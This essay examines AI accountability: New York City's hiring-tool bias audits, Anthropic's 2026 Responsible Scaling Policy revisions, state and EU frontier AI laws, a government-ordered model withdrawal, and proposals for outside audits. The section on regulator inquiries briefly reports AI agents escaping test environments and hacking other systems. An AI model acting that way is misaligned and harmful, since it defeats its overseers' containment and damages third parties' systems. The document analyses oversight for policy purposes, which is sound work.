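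Many of these audits would have been a poor basis for ordering an employer to stop using a tool. Some used randomly generated applicant scores, which give no information about the tool. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unrecorded. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 45/150 to 95/150, and the ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, 28% could have been. A law requiring employers to abandon tools with ratios below 0.8 would first need better audits.

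### The state's review of enforcement

New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department enforcing the law found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls that state auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

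The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and demonstrations of the tools. It has since given the department more money and a new commissioner, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Stricter enforcement should lead to more and better audits, but an employer that publishes an audit with terrible results will still comply with Local Law 144.

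### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks, by contrast, are supposed to set the consequence of a test result before anyone runs the test. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add filters against such requests and protect the model better against theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of causing a catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

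So far, crossing a threshold has led to safeguards and not to a halt. Anthropic activated its third level of protection, ASL-3, for some models in May 2025. OpenAI likewise released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards after rating it "Critical" for hacking. (It hasn't said that GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled, crossed a threshold.)

Under the frameworks, a developer halts only if it can't provide the required safeguards, and Anthropic says that meeting ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost. Higher levels would have tested the promise to pause, because the safeguards they require might be unaffordable or might not exist, but Anthropic changed the policy before reaching those levels.

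### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, has two lists for each threshold, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ greatly. For a model that could help experts create weapons far worse than COVID-19, the industry list includes a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal it. Anthropic's own list extends the ASL-3 protections to more uses and adds policy recommendations for governments. Version 3.0 also drops earlier language implying that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable.

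Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the question, and stronger models are out by the time such trials finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic added that if it paused while less careful developers went ahead, the world could end up less safe.

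The last reason matters most. Ambiguity hadn't stopped Anthropic from acting, since it says it applied the relevant safeguards whenever it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. It could have paused in the same circumstances, but a pause would set the company back more than safeguards would, especially if rivals didn't join in. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and an ambiguous result is much less persuasive.

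In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's blog, Williams and Freund worry mainly that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and explains why it is going ahead would draw much less. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found weakened promises at other developers, but that doesn't show that those developers were copying Anthropic.

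Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably on reflection. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and the old policy let it relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody expects Anthropic to keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which can cover models it uses only internally. But Anthropic still writes the reports, sets its own goals and decides in most cases what to leave out.

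They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since campaigned more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training.

The revised policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research got an early test in November. Version 3.0 sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. On 5 November METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, in an amended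 filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

METR's finding may not have forced the admission. Anthropic said it based the admission on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to be frank. Either way, the policy did not lead to a pause. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before the announcement. The February plan for this threshold consists of research on security, central records of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and a Risk Report with at least one outside reviewer. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

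### What current laws require after a finding

Governments have started to turn parts of these frameworks into law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the rules in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers the Illinois audits. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) describes the EU's powers.

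| Law | Applies from | Standing duties | What a bad result or an incident sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | A bias audit every year | The employer publishes a summary |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework; protection for whistleblowers | The developer reports an incident within 15 days |
| New York State, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The developer reports a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
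| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | An outside auditor may find a fault that the developer missed or played down |
| European Union, AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | The European Commission can test the model, restrict its sale and fine the provider |

Under the state laws, a developer must publish its framework and report incidents, but none of the duties in the table requires it to hold back a model because of a test score. A dangerous capability that hasn't hurt anyone may not count as an incident, though Williams and Freund note that SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. A voluntary policy doesn't automatically become binding either. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so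 it can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing what it has promised regulators.

Of the laws in the table, only the EU's lets a regulator keep a model off the market, and the Commission doesn't have to use that power. The EU's maximum fine is also much larger, at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer the rule covers.

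### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The fastest government action against a released frontier model used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, rather than any of these laws. In June 2026 a US executive order set up a "voluntary framework", explicitly not a licence, under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. These were presumably Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had announced three days earlier. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

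It is unclear what evidence led to the order or what changed before the models came back. Hacking ability is the obvious possibility, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview over it in April, but this is a guess based on the timing. Anthropic may have improved its safeguards in those 19 days, or the government may have finished its own tests and been satisfied. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

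That secrecy is a serious objection to acting this way. A developer that knows which result led to a withdrawal can test for the problem and fix it before launch. If it knows only that a withdrawal happened, it learns to stay on good terms with the government. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the arrangement as licensing in practice, whatever the order says. A licence without published criteria is hard to challenge or to trust. The Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. This doesn't show that the dispute influenced the Commerce Department, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the evidence.

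The order took effect within days of the launch. If the danger was real, waiting for an incident report or a yearly audit would have been far too slow. A government could act that quickly and still publish its reasons afterwards, with the dangerous details removed.

### Inquiries that followed incidents

In autumn 2026, US and European regulators began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly about things that had gone wrong. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The European Commission asked both companies how they test and contain their models after the companies disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, as in the Hugging Face breach.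 Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

Regulators could already have asked plenty of questions about published test results on hacking and deception. But an incident is easier to use because it has a date and a victim, and nobody can reply that the scenario was artificial. The Trade Commission is also using an old power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which applies much more readily to a broken assurance to customers than to a high score on a hacking test.

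The European case may depend on whether the AI Act covers incidents that happened during testing. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption excludes this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act doesn't cover a model that hacked someone before release, even though it covers a released model that might do so. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, see a wider gap of the same kind, because companies use their strongest models internally before release, and rules that start at public deployment don't apply to that use.

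### Who has to answer an audit

Illinois will require audits from 2028, which raises the question of who must respond to them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors check a developer's whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. The full report would go to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public would get a summary. Sending the full report to the board matters because the board can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch.

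The paper grades audits on four levels, according to how much an outsider can rely on them. At the first, which is about the best that happens now, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. The top level would rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Every conclusion would lapse once its assumptions stopped holding, so a developer couldn't rely on last spring's audit for a model released this autumn.

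The paper relies mostly on outsiders who can withhold something, such as a contract or accreditation, to make audits matter. Governments would require audits before buying a system, and insurers would help create demand for them. A new body would supervise auditors and could revoke their accreditation, which would discipline a careless auditor but wouldn't make a developer fix anything. Procurement requirements are also weaker than they sound. The Pentagon went ahead with Grok although another agency had written a critical report, and a buyer in a hurry could likewise go ahead despite a critical audit unless the rule specified which findings barred a purchase.

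Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit that would require developers to act if their staff failed it. They worry that AI now writes so much of the leading developers' code that the staff responsible no longer understand it. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people in charge to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't, they would have to stop that work and hold back any release that depended on it until they could. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to undo earlier releases. Staff could appeal.

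The pause is narrow, so it is easier to accept than a promise to halt a whole model. In the decision model, B is small for a single failure and grows only if failures continue. However, no developer has yet shown that the scheme works, and passing would prove only that somebody understands the work, not that it is safe. Developers would also have to adopt the scheme voluntarily.

### Whether penalties discourage testing

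Attaching penalties to findings may lead to fewer findings, and there is some evidence for this. New York employers paid for audits and kept them private, even though the law penalized them for not publishing and any penalty for bad results would come under other laws. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed when doing so could mean a pause. The autumn inquiries drew on incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, and other companies might respond by looking less closely at their own agents or writing less down.

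This objection is strongest when the company that would pay the penalty also decides whether to test, how to test and what to publish. It is much weaker when somebody else inspects the company. After US safety inspectors named factories in press releases, nearby workplaces became safer, and those workplaces couldn't avoid an inspection by keeping poor records. The European Commission can now test models itself, and the Illinois audits will be compulsory. A law can also put its heaviest penalty on concealment, so that developers are better off reporting a breach within 72 hours than hiding it. That works only if regulators have a fair chance of discovering the concealment, and New York City's record on Local Law 144 suggests that this isn't guaranteed.

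Brundage and colleagues also suggest safe harbours, which protect people who test in good faith from some legal consequences if they follow good practice. Employers in New York had no such protection when they published their audits. Any protection for employers would have to be narrow. A rule that stopped anyone from using a published audit against an employer would probably lead more employers to publish their audits, but it would also remove their main reason to act on a bad one. Protecting employers for a few months while they repair or replace the tool would keep that reason in place.
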